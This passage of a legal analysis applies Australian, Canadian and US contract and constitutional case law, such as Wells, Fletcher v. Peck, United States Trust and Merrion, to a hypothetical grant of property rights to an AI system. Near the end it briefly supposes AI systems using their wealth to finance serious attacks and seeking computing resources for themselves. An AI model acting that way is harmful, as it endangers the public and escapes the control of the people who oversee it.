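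The judges upheld the provisions that voided the proposals and the awards, but declined to rule on the ban on liability, the ban on payment or the duty to reimburse the state, because no live dispute yet depended on them. They also left open whether a state agreement could ever contain a manner-and-form rule that binds a later parliament. AUSPUBLAW's *Manner and form mysteries highlighted but unresolved in Mineralogy v WA* (2021) describes this question as unresolved. Edelman, who wrote separately, thought a rule that required an outside party's consent would need much clearer words, and perhaps a referendum to bring it into force. He acknowledged that the act might make investors wary of the state, but called those consequences "political, not legal." The companies were left with a possible claim outside domestic law, under Australia's trade agreement with Singapore.

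Western Australia argued that if the agreement was a statute, it was hard to see how the companies could claim damages for breach of contract. When a later parliament amends a statute, it changes the law without breaking a promise. Edelman thought that an agreement could have the force of statute and still be a contract, with the right to damages intact. A careful drafter of a grant of AI rights would remove any doubt by stating in the act of year 0 that the agreement remains an enforceable contract.

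### Payment as the default in Canada

In the Australian cases, the parliaments used clear words to override a deal, so the judges did not need to decide what happens when an act does not mention compensation. The Supreme Court of Canada faced that question in *Wells v. Newfoundland* (1999). Newfoundland had abolished Andrew Wells's post on its public utilities board by statute when it reorganized the board. He had served four and a half years and was six months short of qualifying for a pension. The cabinet ordered that he receive no compensation.

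The trial judge ruled against Wells, relying on a 1934 Privy Council decision that an officeholder whose post was abolished by statute got nothing unless the statute provided for payment. The province's Court of Appeal reversed the ruling and awarded him two and a half years' salary plus pension benefits, according to *Civil service employment “not feudal servitude”, SCC rules*, a commentary by the law firm Emond Harnden. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the award.

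The court reasoned that Wells had a contract. The legislature could abolish his job, but it could deny him compensation only in clear and explicit words. It had not done so, and the cabinet could not deny him compensation by its own order. The decision also undermined the comparison Rowlatt had drawn in *The Amphitrite*. Nelligan Law's *Wrongful Dismissal* explains that, before *Wells*, the Crown could generally dismiss such officeholders without compensation unless a statute or contract clearly provided otherwise.

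The same court considered a statute with clear words four years later, in *Authorson v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2003). For decades the federal government had managed the pensions of disabled veterans who could not manage their own money, without investing the funds or paying interest on them. Joseph Authorson sued on behalf of these veterans. The government stopped disputing that it had breached its duty as trustee of their money, and relied instead on a statute providing that "no claim shall be made" for interest from before 1990.

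The veterans invoked the Canadian Bill of Rights, a 1960 statute under which nobody may lose the enjoyment of property except by due process of law. They won in two courts, then lost unanimously in the Supreme Court. The Court held that the Bill of Rights entitled people to notice and a hearing when a court or tribunal decided their individual case, but not when Parliament passed a law. The only process due from Parliament was three readings in each house and royal assent. The Bill of Rights also did not guarantee payment when a statute unambiguously took property. Justice Major conceded that the law took a claim "from a vulnerable group, in disregard of the Crown's fiduciary duty" (quoted in vLex's *Today's Trial*), but concluded that Parliament had the power to do so.

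*Wells* and *Authorson* are consistent with one rule, that the government must pay unless a statute plainly says otherwise. British courts start with a similar presumption. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords held that the government owed compensation for a London hotel it had taken over during the war. Lord Atkinson said that judges should not read a statute as taking property without compensation unless its words clearly require that. Both the War Damage Act and Western Australia's act had such words.

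### The seizure and the levy

Applying these cases to the sample grant is again an inference. If the act of year 6 transferred the bonds and computing contracts to the Treasury without mentioning compensation, the AI system would have a good claim for about $100 million, both under the agreement and under the presumption against taking property without compensation. The promise would therefore bind the government to pay. If Parliament added a sentence stating that no compensation was payable under any contract or rule of law, the claim would be worth nothing.

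After seizing the property, Parliament could wait to see what the AI system claimed and then cancel the claim, as Western Australia did three months before the hearing. The AI system would not be safe until it had been paid, and perhaps not even then, since Parliament could pass another act to take the money back.

The levy is a harder case. If Parliament imposes it without mentioning the agreement, the AI system can argue from *Wells* that the act changed the tax law but left the contract alone, so the government owes damages for breach. The government would reply that Parliament cannot have meant to collect a tax and hand the same amount back as damages. Newfoundland had no reply as strong, because it could abolish Wells's post and still pay him without defeating the purpose of the reorganization. The government might also invoke Rowlatt's rule and argue that a promise about future taxes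 was never the commercial part of the bargain.

The government could avoid some of this difficulty by promising to reimburse the AI system for any special tax, instead of promising not to impose one. International bonds often include a similar term, which requires the borrower to pay extra if a new tax reduces the lender's interest. Under such an agreement, the government would remain free to tax the AI system but would owe it an ordinary debt, so a court could enforce both the tax and the contract. A later act could cancel this debt too, but it would have to do so openly.

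How much protection this gives depends on whether legislators mind publicly repudiating a debt, and the amount owed probably affects that. Newfoundland owed Wells a few years' pay, and its legislature never passed an act to deny it. Western Australia faced a claim about as large as its annual budget and legislated against it within three days. These few cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that one grant of $100 million would be safer than many such grants. If a thousand AI systems held the same agreement, the government could owe $100 billion, and legislators would be much more tempted to deny compensation.

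## The US Contracts Clause from Fletcher v. Peck to the present test

If a US state made the sample grant, the AI system could ask a court to declare the act of year 6 void because it broke a contract. The landowners of Stepney and the mining companies of Western Australia could not get that remedy. The court's authority would come from the Contracts Clause in Article I, section 10 of the US Constitution, under which "No State shall" pass any "Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts." A state legislature cannot repeal the clause, and the Heritage Foundation's commentary on it, *Obligation of Contract*, points out that Congress cannot excuse a state from it.

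The clause binds the states and not Congress, so a federal promise needs some other protection. It also covers only contracts that already exist when the legislature acts. Rufus King proposed such a clause at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, borrowing from an ordinance for the Northwest Territory that protected private contracts "previously formed." The final text dropped both that phrase and the word "private," but another delegate, James Wilson, told the Convention that the clause would prevent "retrospective interferences only."

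The Supreme Court took Wilson's view in *Ogden v. Saunders* (1827), by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the law in force when people sign a contract forms part of it, so a law passed before the contract cannot impair it. Chief Justice John Marshall dissented, asking what would be left of the clause if a state declared all future contracts subject to legislative control. According to Justia's *Obligation of Contracts*, an annotated edition of the clause, this was the only time a majority of the Court abandoned his leadership.

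Under *Ogden*, the year 6 legislature could ban all new contracts with AI systems without violating the clause. The clause would cover the year 0 agreement, unless a law already in force when it was made allowed the state to cancel it.

### From land grant to contract

In January 1795, the Georgia legislature sold four land companies about 35 million acres, most of what is now Alabama and Mississippi, for roughly $500,000, or less than 2 cents an acre. Most of the legislators who voted for the sale had taken bribes or owned stakes in the companies, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Fletcher v. Peck* (2020). Voters removed several of them, and in February 1796 the new legislature declared the sale void. It ordered officials to delete the sale from the public records, barred the deeds as evidence of title, and had the original act publicly burned. Buyers could get their money back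 only if it was still in the treasury and they claimed it within eight months.

The companies had already resold much of the land. In 1803 John Peck of Massachusetts sold 15,000 acres to Robert Fletcher of New Hampshire for $3,000 and guaranteed that no later act of Georgia had impaired the title. Fletcher sued him, claiming that the 1796 act had done so. Both men probably wanted the courts to uphold the title, and Justice William Johnson remarked that the suit looked like a "feigned case."

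Writing for the Court in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Marshall accepted that a legislature cannot bind its successors through general laws. But he reasoned that once the governor had conveyed the land under the 1795 act, the buyers owned it, and repealing the act could not change what had already happened.

Marshall then argued that a grant of land is a contract. Lawyers call it an executed contract, meaning one that has already been carried out, but Marshall thought it still contained a continuing promise by the seller not to reclaim what it had sold. Since the Contracts Clause does not distinguish a state's contracts from those of private individuals, he concluded that Georgia could not pass a law breaking that promise.

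Marshall's argument was weakest where it treated a grant as a contract. The buyers had no written promise from Georgia that it would never take the land back, so Marshall had to imply one. Johnson agreed that Georgia could not revoke its grant, but he relied on "the reason and nature of things" rather than the Contracts Clause. He worried that Marshall's reading would prevent states from taking land for public use even if they paid for it. Marshall hedged, concluding that either "general principles" or the Constitution restrained Georgia.

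The decision also depended on the buyers' innocence. Peck had acquired his interest in 1800, four years after Georgia burned the act, but he claimed only that nobody in his chain of title had known of the bribery before the first resale in August 1795, and Marshall accepted that as enough. Marshall also suggested that Georgia might have been justified in cancelling the grant as far as it benefited the guilty parties. The AI system in the sample grant deals directly with the state, so its position would be much weaker if it had obtained its agreement by bribery.

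The ruling did not give all the speculators their land. Congress settled their claims in 1814, and a teaching text titled *Fletcher v. Peck* puts the cost at $5 million.

### A tax exemption and a college charter

The closest early precedent for the sample grant is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Jersey v. Wilson* (1812). In 1758 the Delaware Indians remaining in New Jersey gave up their claims to the southern part of the colony. In return, the legislature bought them land to live on and provided that the land "shall not hereafter be subject to any tax." In 1801 the legislature let them sell the land so they could join relatives in New York. George Painter and others bought it in 1803. A year later the legislature repealed the exemption and local officials taxed the new owners.

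The Court held that the repeal was void. Marshall found every element of a contract, including an offer, agreed terms and something of value given in return. He also held that the exemption belonged to the land and not to the Delaware personally, because attaching it to the land raised the price they could get. New Jersey could have allowed the sale only if they gave up the exemption, but it had not. An AI system that had handed over a drug design in return for protection from special taxes could make much the same argument.

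When some of the landowners challenged a tax assessment for 1876, the Court ruled in *Given v. Wright* (1886) that they had surrendered their exemption by paying the tax without objection for about 60 years after the 1812 decision. It added that a much shorter period would have been enough. An AI system would therefore need to contest a special levy promptly.

The Court extended the clause to corporate charters in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). George III's 1769 charter for the college named 12 trustees and let them choose their successors. In 1816 New Hampshire turned the college into a university, raised the number of trustees to 21, and created a board of 25 overseers with a veto over major decisions. The governor and his council would appoint the additional trustees and most of the overseers. The trustees under the 1769 charter sued William Woodward to recover the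 college's records, seal and account books.

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, Marshall treated the college's charter as a contract between the Crown, the donors and the trustees. The donors had given money and land in reliance on it, and New Hampshire had inherited the Crown's obligations. He conceded that the British Parliament could have annulled the charter at any time. New Hampshire's legislature could have done so too, subject only to the state constitution, until the US Constitution took effect and its Contracts Clause removed that power.

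Marshall also read the clause to protect only agreements that concern "property, or some object of value," and that people can enforce in court. It does not stop a state from reorganizing its own government, and he saw no conflict between the clause and ordinary divorce laws. Later decisions therefore left states free to change the powers of towns and the salaries of officials. A state defending the acts of year 6 would benefit from describing an AI system's legal capacity as a status, like marriage, while the AI system would describe its holding as property.

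Justice Joseph Story, who agreed with the result, wrote that if legislatures wanted the power to change a charter, "it must be reserved in the grant." States followed this advice and began to reserve the right to amend, alter or repeal charters, first in individual charters and then in general laws that covered all later ones. Some put the reservation in their constitutions. The difference matters, Justia explains, because a legislature granting a new charter can override an earlier statute but not the state constitution.

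In *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a railway company's charter because the state had reserved the power to do so. The company lost its right to operate, but not the property it had acquired. When a state dissolves a corporation this way, its assets go to its creditors and then its shareholders, not to the state.

A state's constitution could keep the sample grant from binding later legislatures. Ohio's bars the legislature from granting "special privileges or immunities" that it cannot later revoke, and a court there might regard 30 years of protection from special taxes as such an immunity. Tennessee's constitution of 1870 required the state to tax property uniformly, and in *Railroad Companies v. Gaines* (1878) the Supreme Court held that the legislature therefore could not promise a railway different treatment. A promise not to single out an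 AI system for taxation is easier to reconcile with uniformity than a complete exemption, but a drafter would have to check the particular state's constitution.

### Powers that no state can sell

Even when a state has reserved nothing, US courts hold that it cannot give up certain powers by contract, whatever it receives in return. These "reserved powers" include eminent domain (the power to take private property for public use with compensation) and the police power (the power to legislate to protect health, safety and morals).

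Vermont gave a company the exclusive right to run a toll bridge near Brattleboro for 100 years. Well before the term ended, local authorities took the bridge for a free public road and awarded the company $4,000. The company argued that this impaired its charter, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *West River Bridge Co. v. Dix* (1848). It reasoned that a right granted by the state is property like any other, and that the state can take it if it pays.

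The Vermont charter did not promise that the state would never take the bridge. Pennsylvania came closer to such a promise in 1854, when it agreed not to open streets through the grounds of the Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia without the hospital's consent. In return, the hospital gave up land and money for streets elsewhere. The city later decided to run a street through the grounds anyway. In *Pennsylvania Hospital v. Philadelphia* (1917), the Supreme Court held that the agreement could not prevent this, because a state cannot bargain away its power of eminent domain.

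These decisions answered Johnson's worry about *Fletcher* by allowing a state to take back what it sold if it pays for it. The law professor Serkin argues in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law* (2011) that eminent domain is an essential way for a government to regain control over its predecessors' choices. He is concerned that many states have restricted its use, because this makes their earlier contracts and land sales harder to undo.

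The police power is more dangerous to someone holding a state's promise, because the state may not have to pay anything. In 1867 Mississippi chartered a company to run a lottery for 25 years, in return for $5,000 up front and further annual payments. The state then adopted a constitution that banned lotteries, and its legislature passed an act to enforce the ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). The company had paid for its charter, but the Court thought it could only have bought permission that the state could withdraw at will.

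Two cases about New Orleans monopolies show when the Court let governments revoke exclusive rights. It let Louisiana end a slaughterhouse company's exclusive rights without compensation, since slaughtering animals affects public health. But when the city tried to revoke a gas company's 50-year franchise, the Court ruled for the company because it saw no danger to health, morals or safety.

A different limit applies to land under navigable water. In 1869 Illinois granted the Illinois Central Railroad nearly a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan along the Chicago waterfront, then repealed the grant four years later. In *Illinois Central Railroad Co. v. Illinois* (1892), the Court upheld the repeal by four votes to three, reasoning that the state held the land in trust for the public and could not abandon control of the harbor. Georgia could not undo its corrupt sale of about 35,000 times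 as much land. The outcomes differed because of the public's right to use navigable waters, not because of the size of the grants or the honesty of the legislators. Bonds and ordinary computing contracts seem far outside this rule.

No government can survive without the power to tax, and several nineteenth-century justices thought it belonged among the powers a state cannot sell, but they never won a majority. Justia describes a 1952 case in which Georgia tried to tax a railway despite a charter exemption dating from 1833. The Supreme Court allowed the company to seek a federal injunction against the tax.

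### The modern test

In the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court generally asked whether a law impaired a contract and whether a reserved power excused it. The Great Depression changed that approach. In April 1933, Minnesota allowed courts to give homeowners more time to buy back their property after foreclosure. The extension could not run past May 1, 1935, and homeowners had to pay a reasonable rent in the meantime. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that every contract is subject to the state's reasonable use of its power to protect the public.

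Once courts read that power into every contract, they have to decide how much impairment the clause allows and for what purpose. The law upheld in *Blaisdell* was the kind of debtor relief that the framers had wanted to prevent, as the decision's critics have argued ever since. But the following year the Court struck down an Arkansas law that left bondholders with little practical means of enforcing their security. Justice Benjamin Cardozo objected to delays "so piled up as to make the remedy a shadow."

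The Court became stricter about a state's own promises in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977). In 1962 New Jersey and New York had promised investors that the Port Authority, which runs the region's bridges and tunnels, would limit how much of its revenue went to subsidizing passenger trains. Both states repealed the promise in 1974 to spend more on public transport. The Port Authority was still paying its bondholders, but a trustee for them argued that the repeal had removed part of their security.

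The Court ruled 4–3 for the bondholders. It held that a state must show that impairing its own contract is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose. Courts should not simply accept the legislature's judgment on these points, because a state has a financial interest in escaping its debts. The Court found the repeal unnecessary because the states could have changed the promise less drastically or discouraged driving by other means, and unreasonable because the need for better public transport was already clear in 1962. Justice William Brennan wrote for the three dissenters that the bondholders had lost little and that elected governments should be free to abandon a predecessor's policy.

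The majority also had to explain why the promise was not void under *Stone*. It distinguished surrendering the police power from taking on a debt. It wrote that "the power to enter into effective financial contracts cannot be questioned," whatever a state might be unable to promise in other areas. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since the promise to bondholders also restricted transport policy. The Court treated the promise as financial because it concerned the use of money that secured the bonds.

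A year later, in *Allied Structural Steel Co. v. Spannaus* (1978), the Court applied the clause to a private contract. Minnesota had passed a law requiring certain employers to pay for additional pensions if they closed their offices in the state. Under the law, Allied owed about $185,000 that its own pension plan had not required. The Court struck down the law by five votes to three. It held that a more severe impairment needs a better justification, and that this law imposed a sudden, permanent burden on a small group of employers in an area the state had not previously regulated.

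In *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power & Light Co.* (1983), the Court arranged these ideas into a sequence. Kansas had limited price increases under existing natural gas contracts, and a producer claimed the higher price that its contract allowed. All nine justices upheld the law. The industry was already so heavily regulated that the producer had little reason to expect its price clause to remain untouched. Combined with the rules for a state's own contracts in *United States Trust*, the test runs as follows:

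1. A court asks whether there was a valid contract. If the state made it, the court also asks whether the state could give up the power in question.
2. The court asks whether the new law substantially impairs the contract. If not, the law stands.
3. If the impairment is substantial, the state needs a significant and legitimate public purpose, such as dealing with a broad economic or social problem. It does not need an emergency.
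4. The court asks whether the law is a reasonable and appropriate way to achieve that purpose. It generally defers to the legislature, but much less so when the state is escaping its own obligation.

The Court added detail to the second step in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). Mark Sveen had named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary of his life insurance in 1998. Minnesota later passed a law that automatically cancels the naming of a spouse as beneficiary when the couple divorces. Sveen and Melin divorced in 2007, and he died in 2011 without changing the beneficiary. Melin argued that the law could not apply to a policy he had bought before the law was passed.

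The Court ruled against her by eight votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan considered how far the law undermined the bargain, whether it upset reasonable expectations, and whether the policyholder could have protected his rights. She thought most divorced people would want the change, and anyone who didn't could reverse it by sending the insurer a form. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, arguing that the text forbids any law that impairs a contract and gives courts no basis for weighing the damage against the benefits.

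### How often claims succeed

The clause was once among the most effective limits on state legislation. In *The Contract Clause of the Constitution* (1938), the political scientist Benjamin Wright counted 75 decisions before 1889 in which the Supreme Court struck down state laws under the clause, nearly half of all its decisions invalidating state laws in that period. In the four decades after *Spannaus*, through *Sveen*, the Court struck down no state laws under the clause.

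This record is a poor guide to the odds for the sample grant, because many of the later Supreme Court cases concerned private contracts. The Heritage Foundation observes that the Court has remained more suspicious of states that use legislation to escape their own promises, and that public employee pensions have become the most active area of litigation. Claimants in public employment disputes have won some cases and lost others.

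Indiana promised experienced teachers tenure, and in 1938 the Supreme Court held that the state had impaired a teacher's contract by repealing the promise. In 2011 Indiana changed its rules on layoffs, and a school district dismissed Joseph Elliott, a tenured teacher, while keeping teachers without tenure. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that applying the new rules to him also violated the Contracts Clause. In 2006, however, a different federal appeals court allowed officials to freeze the wages of unionized teachers in Buffalo, New York, because the city was in a severe fiscal crisis. Even a court that defers less to a state may find the state's reasons sufficient.

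New Jersey's experience is more discouraging because its legislature had tried hard to bind itself. In 2011 it passed a law declaring that members of its pension funds had a contractual right to annual state payments into those funds. The governor then cut one year's payment by about $1.6 billion. In *Burgos v. State* (2015), New Jersey's highest court ruled 5–2 that the promise was not an enforceable contract. The state constitution required voter approval for large long-term debts and left spending decisions to each year's legislature, so the 2011 legislature could not commit its successors in this way.

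The same year, Illinois's highest court struck down a state law that reduced pension benefits. It relied on the state constitution, which provides that these benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired," and not on the federal Contracts Clause. Together, the two rulings suggest that an AI system's lawyers would need to study the state constitution at least as carefully as the federal one.

### The seizure

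Extending these cases to an AI system is again an inference, and it assumes that the system can be a party to a contract and sue to enforce it.

The sample grant passes the first step reasonably well. A signed agreement that trades a drug design for protection is a specific exchange, like the one in *Wilson*. Michigan, by contrast, once offered a bounty to anyone who would make salt, and the Supreme Court treated that offer as a general policy that the state could end at any time.

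Suppose the act of year 6 transfers the $100 million holding to the state treasury and offers nothing in return. This is a total impairment. If the only purpose is to raise money, the state would almost certainly fail the last step, because under *United States Trust* a state cannot cancel an obligation just because it has found a better use for the money. The act would then be void, so the clause would bind the state by invalidity. The AI system could also invoke the separate constitutional rule that a state must pay just compensation for property it takes.

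Suppose instead that the act offers the market value of everything it takes. *Pennsylvania Hospital* suggests that the promise not to seize the holding could not prevent this, provided the state had a public use for the property. The promise would then only require the state to pay for what it took. This matters little for the bonds, since a state gains nothing by paying $60 million for bonds worth $60 million. The computing contracts are a more likely target, especially if processing time had become scarce and the state wanted it for hospitals or emergency services. The AI system would receive the contracts' current value, not the original price.

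### The levy

The clause would help most against the special levy. A state can bargain away its power to tax, as *Wilson* and the 1952 railway case show, so the levy does not fall within the reserved powers. The impairment is substantial because the levy would exhaust the holding before the promise expired. Unlike Sveen, an AI system could not avoid the damage by filing a form.

The state might say that it needed the money for workers who had lost their jobs to AI systems. The levy would serve that purpose, which is a significant public one. But the state could raise the same money through a general tax, which the agreement allows. It would also have trouble calling the problem unforeseen, since people were already debating job losses from AI when it signed the agreement. The levy therefore looks neither necessary nor reasonable under *United States Trust*.

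A legislature would be more likely to succeed if it disguised the levy as a general tax on large holdings of computing contracts. A court would then have to decide how much the state had promised, and courts read such promises narrowly.

### Getting the money

A party that wins at every step of the test may still not be paid. According to the Heritage Foundation's commentary, courts do not award damages under the clause itself. A state's ordinary refusal to pay usually does not violate the clause, because the state has broken the contract without changing the law that makes the contract binding. The injured party has to sue for breach.

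Sovereign immunity, the rule that a government can be sued only where it has consented, can block a Contracts Clause claim. Louisiana issued bonds in 1874 and then adopted a constitution that cancelled some of the interest. A bondholder sued in federal court, arguing that this violated the Contracts Clause. In *Hans v. Louisiana* (1890), the Supreme Court dismissed the case because Louisiana had not agreed to be sued. Many states now allow contract claims in their own courts, but the Court held in 1857 that a state may withdraw its consent even after a lawsuit has begun.

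Plaintiffs can often get around this by seeking an injunction against an official. A court can order a tax collector not to enforce a void levy, or a treasurer not to seize bonds that an AI system already has. Courts are much less willing to order officials to pay money from the treasury, so the form of the asset matters. If the sample grant gave the AI system $100 million in federal or corporate bonds, the state would have to seize them to take back the grant, and a court could intervene. If it gave the AI system the state's own bonds, the state could just stop paying, and the AI system would be in the same position as Mr. Hans.

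### The exclusion law

A declaration that AI systems cannot own property is the hardest case for a court. It would harm an AI system as completely as a seizure, but the state would present it as a general safety law rather than a way to escape a bargain. In *Stone*, the lottery company had paid for its charter, yet it lost everything when the state decided that lotteries were harmful. If a court accepted that ownership by AI systems was dangerous in the same way, it could hold that the state never had the power to promise them property rights, and the AI system would lose at the first step.

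The AI system could reply that the state promised to leave particular assets alone, which is closer to the gas franchise in New Orleans than to a lottery. It could also rely on nineteenth-century cases in which the Court held that the means of enforcing a contract are part of its obligation, and struck down laws that left creditors with a right they could not use. An exclusion law would leave the agreement formally intact but prevent anyone from suing on it.

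If the case reached the later steps, much would depend on why the legislature acted. A change in public opinion alone would be a weak reason, because everyone knew in year 0 that property rights for AI systems were controversial. If AI systems had since used their wealth to finance serious attacks, the state could cite a strong safety purpose and a change of circumstances. The court would still ask whether the legislature could have used milder measures, such as supervising how AI systems spent their money, banning particular purchases, or applying the law only to property acquired after year 6.

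A deadline might also help the state. An act that gave every AI system two years to sell its property and direct the proceeds to a human or a company would do less damage than immediate forfeiture and would look more like the insurance law in *Sveen*. An AI system that wanted the processing time for itself would hardly consider this an adequate substitute. The rule for dissolved corporations also supports allowing a sale instead of forfeiture, since even a valid repeal of a charter does not transfer a company's property to the state.

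### Why a promise of money is safer

The agreement would be safer if the state promised to pay a fixed sum whenever it removed the AI system's right to own property, instead of promising never to remove it. A promise not to regulate exposes people who had no part in the bargain to any danger the legislature later discovers. If the state has only promised to pay, the legislature can protect those people at a known cost. This difference is why courts could refuse to enforce Mississippi's deal with the lottery company and still enforce promises to bondholders.

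A court might refuse to enforce the payment clause if the sum were large enough to prevent the state from acting. Justia describes an 1826 New York case in which the city had sold land for a church and cemetery, guaranteed the buyers undisturbed use, and later banned burials there. The church asked only for damages, but the court refused, reasoning that the city had no power to make a contract that would "embarrass" its legislative powers. *United States Trust* gives financial promises a firmer basis than they had then, but the repeal in that case threatened no one's health. A drafter could reduce the risk by setting the payment at the market value of what the AI system would lose, so that a court would see it as compensation and not as a penalty for legislating.

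## The unmistakability doctrine

The unmistakability doctrine is the US rule that a government gives up a sovereign power by contract only if the contract says so unmistakably. A sovereign power is one a government has because it governs, such as the power to tax or regulate. In an ordinary dispute over an unclear contract term, a judge looks for the most likely meaning and often resolves any remaining doubt against the party that drafted the term. If the term would limit a sovereign power, the judge resolves the doubt in the government's favor, even if the government drafted it. If a US state had signed the sample grant, this rule could decide whether the special levy broke the agreement.

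### How it differs from neighboring rules

The unmistakability doctrine is a rule for interpreting a state's contracts, while the reserved powers cases limit what a state can promise at all. Mississippi's lottery company would have lost however its contract was worded, because a state cannot contract away its police power. A state can contract away part of its power to tax, so the outcome of a dispute over a tax promise usually depends on the wording.

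Courts also presume that a statute sets policy rather than offering a contract. That presumption matters when a court is deciding whether the government made a promise at all. A signed agreement settles that question, but courts still apply the unmistakability doctrine to each of its terms.

The sovereign acts doctrine applies after a court has found that the federal government failed to do what it promised. Under this rule, the government as contractor is not liable for its public and general acts as lawmaker. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man had bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it by a certain time. The federal agency running the railroads then stopped all freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his order arrived. The Supreme Court awarded him nothing. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Justice David Souter explained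 that a private seller could have pleaded the embargo as an excuse, and that the Court had let the government do the same even though another part of the government had imposed it.

### Silence about taxes and competitors

Rhode Island chartered the Providence Bank in 1791. The charter, which Justia reprints, made the bank "able and capable in law" to own and sell property and to sue and be sued, but did not mention taxes. In 1822 the state taxed every bank within its borders except the Bank of the United States. The rate eventually reached $1.25 per thousand dollars of paid-in capital, or about $312 a year on the $250,000 the bank had planned to raise. The bank refused to pay. It argued that a legislature could use taxation to take all the bank's profits, so Rhode Island must have given up the power to tax it when it granted the charter.

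In *Providence Bank v. Billings* (1830), a bank argued that its charter implicitly exempted it from state taxes, because a heavy enough tax could destroy it. The argument drew partly on Chief Justice Marshall's own statement in 1819, when he stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank, that the power to tax involves the power to destroy. Marshall ruled against Providence Bank, explaining that the Maryland case rested on the supremacy of federal law. A heavy enough tax could also take everything a farm produced, yet nobody thought that a grant of public land exempted the owner from taxes. When New Jersey exempted the land of the Delaware Indians, it did so expressly. Marshall reasoned that incorporation gives a group of people the legal capacity of an individual, and individuals pay taxes. By the same reasoning, a law that gave an AI system the capacity to own property would not protect it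 from a tax, even a ruinous one.

The Court extended this approach to competition in *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837). Massachusetts had chartered a company in 1785 to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown. In 1828 it chartered a second company to build a nearby bridge that would become free once the builders had recovered their costs. The first company's charter contained no promise to keep competitors away, but the company argued that its right to collect tolls was worthless without one. Chief Justice Roger Taney refused to read a monopoly into the charter. He feared that old turnpike companies would otherwise claim the same protection against canals and railways. Justice Joseph Story dissented, arguing that investors would not pay for public works if a state could destroy their income.

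A legislature could surrender a power with a short phrase. An Ohio banking law of 1845 required banks to pay the state 6 percent of their profits "in lieu of all taxes." When Ohio later tried to tax them more heavily, the Supreme Court ruled in 1854 that the state was bound by the 1845 terms, though Justia notes that the justices were closely divided. The Court enforced the same law again in *Jefferson Branch Bank v. Skelly* (1862), writing that a state surrenders a sovereign power only in "terms too plain to be mistaken."

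St. Louis's agreements with its street railways had no such phrase. The companies paid the city $25 a year per car in return for the use of the streets, and the city later added a tax based on the number of passengers. The companies claimed that the tax broke their agreements, but the Court ruled for the city in 1908. Under its test, as quoted in the Supreme Court's *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982), a government keeps its taxing power unless it surrenders that power "in terms which admit of no other reasonable interpretation." The $25 could reasonably have been a charge for using the streets, which would leave the city free to tax the companies as well.

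The same year, the Court decided *Home Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Los Angeles*. Los Angeles had granted a telephone franchise that set maximum rates, and then ordered the company to charge less. The company argued that the city had agreed to let it charge up to the maximum. The Court called the surrender of a governmental power "a very grave act" and held that both the contract and the city's authority to make it "must clearly and unmistakably appear." California had authorized the city to set telephone rates, but had not plainly authorized it to promise to stop. So even a clearly worded promise binds a government only if the official who signs it has clear authority to make that particular promise.

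### Leases, a riverbed and Social Security

*Merrion* gave the doctrine its modern wording. The Jicarilla Apache Tribe had leased land to oil and gas companies in return for royalties and rent, for as long as the wells were profitable. The leases did not mention taxes, and the tribe later taxed the oil and gas the companies extracted. The dissenting justices thought the tribe could have made a tax a condition of entering its land, but could not add one after letting the companies in. The majority answered that the tribe had acted as a commercial partner when it signed the leases and as a government when it imposed the tax. The Court wrote that sovereign power remains intact "unless surrendered in unmistakable terms," so the tribe had not given up its power to tax by signing leases that did not mention it.

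Asking for money instead of an exemption does not necessarily avoid the problem. The Cherokee Nation owned part of the bed of the Arkansas River under a treaty, and federal work to improve navigation damaged it. The tribe accepted that the work could go ahead and asked only for compensation. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1987 because the tribe had no claim to payment unless the government had given up its power over navigation, and the treaty did not mention giving up that power.

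The Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed to Social Security Entrapment* (1986) is more worrying for a drafter, because the promise there was written. In 1951 California agreed to bring its public employees into Social Security, the federal old-age and disability insurance program. The agreement let the state withdraw on two years' notice. By 1983 so many states and local governments were leaving that Congress abolished the right to withdraw, even for those that had already given notice. California had given notice for 71 local bodies with about 34,000 employees.

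The Court ruled unanimously for the federal government. The Social Security Act had always reserved to Congress the right "to alter, amend, or repeal any provision," in the words of the Social Security Administration's *Reservation of Power*. California's withdrawal clause copied the act as it then stood, and the agreement said that its terms conformed to the act. The Court therefore held that when Congress changed the act, it changed the agreement too. It added that the clause, unlike government bonds or insurance for which people had paid premiums, was not property, because California had not bargained for it or given anything in particular for it. An AI system that had delivered a drug design in return for its tax protection would have a better claim than California did, if the act behind its agreement contained no similar reservation.

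### When a statute is a contract

In 1970 Congress created Amtrak to take over passenger trains that were losing money. A railroad that signed an agreement with Amtrak and paid it a fee would be "relieved of all its responsibilities" for intercity passenger service. Congress later required the railroads to reimburse Amtrak for carrying their employees, retirees and families free or at reduced fares. Five railroads sued, arguing that the 1970 act was a contract in which the United States had promised them permanent relief.

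The railroads lost in the Supreme Court in *National R. Passenger Corp. v. A. T. & S. F. R. Co* (1985). The Court presumed that a law "merely declares a policy" that a later legislature can change, and required the railroads to show that Congress had intended to bind itself. The act used the word "contract" repeatedly, but for deals between the railroads and Amtrak, which Congress had set up as a nongovernmental company. Congress had also reserved the right to repeal or amend the act. The railroads had paid Amtrak only about half of what they had been losing on passenger trains in a single year, and the Court did not believe that Congress would have sold them a permanent exemption for so little.

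New Jersey and New York used very different words in their 1962 promise to the Port Authority's bondholders. In the statute, the two states "covenant and agree with each other and with the holders of any affected bonds." Their intention to make a contract was so obvious that nobody disputed it in court. The Court also mentioned an easier method, in which the statute provides for an official to sign a written contract for the state.

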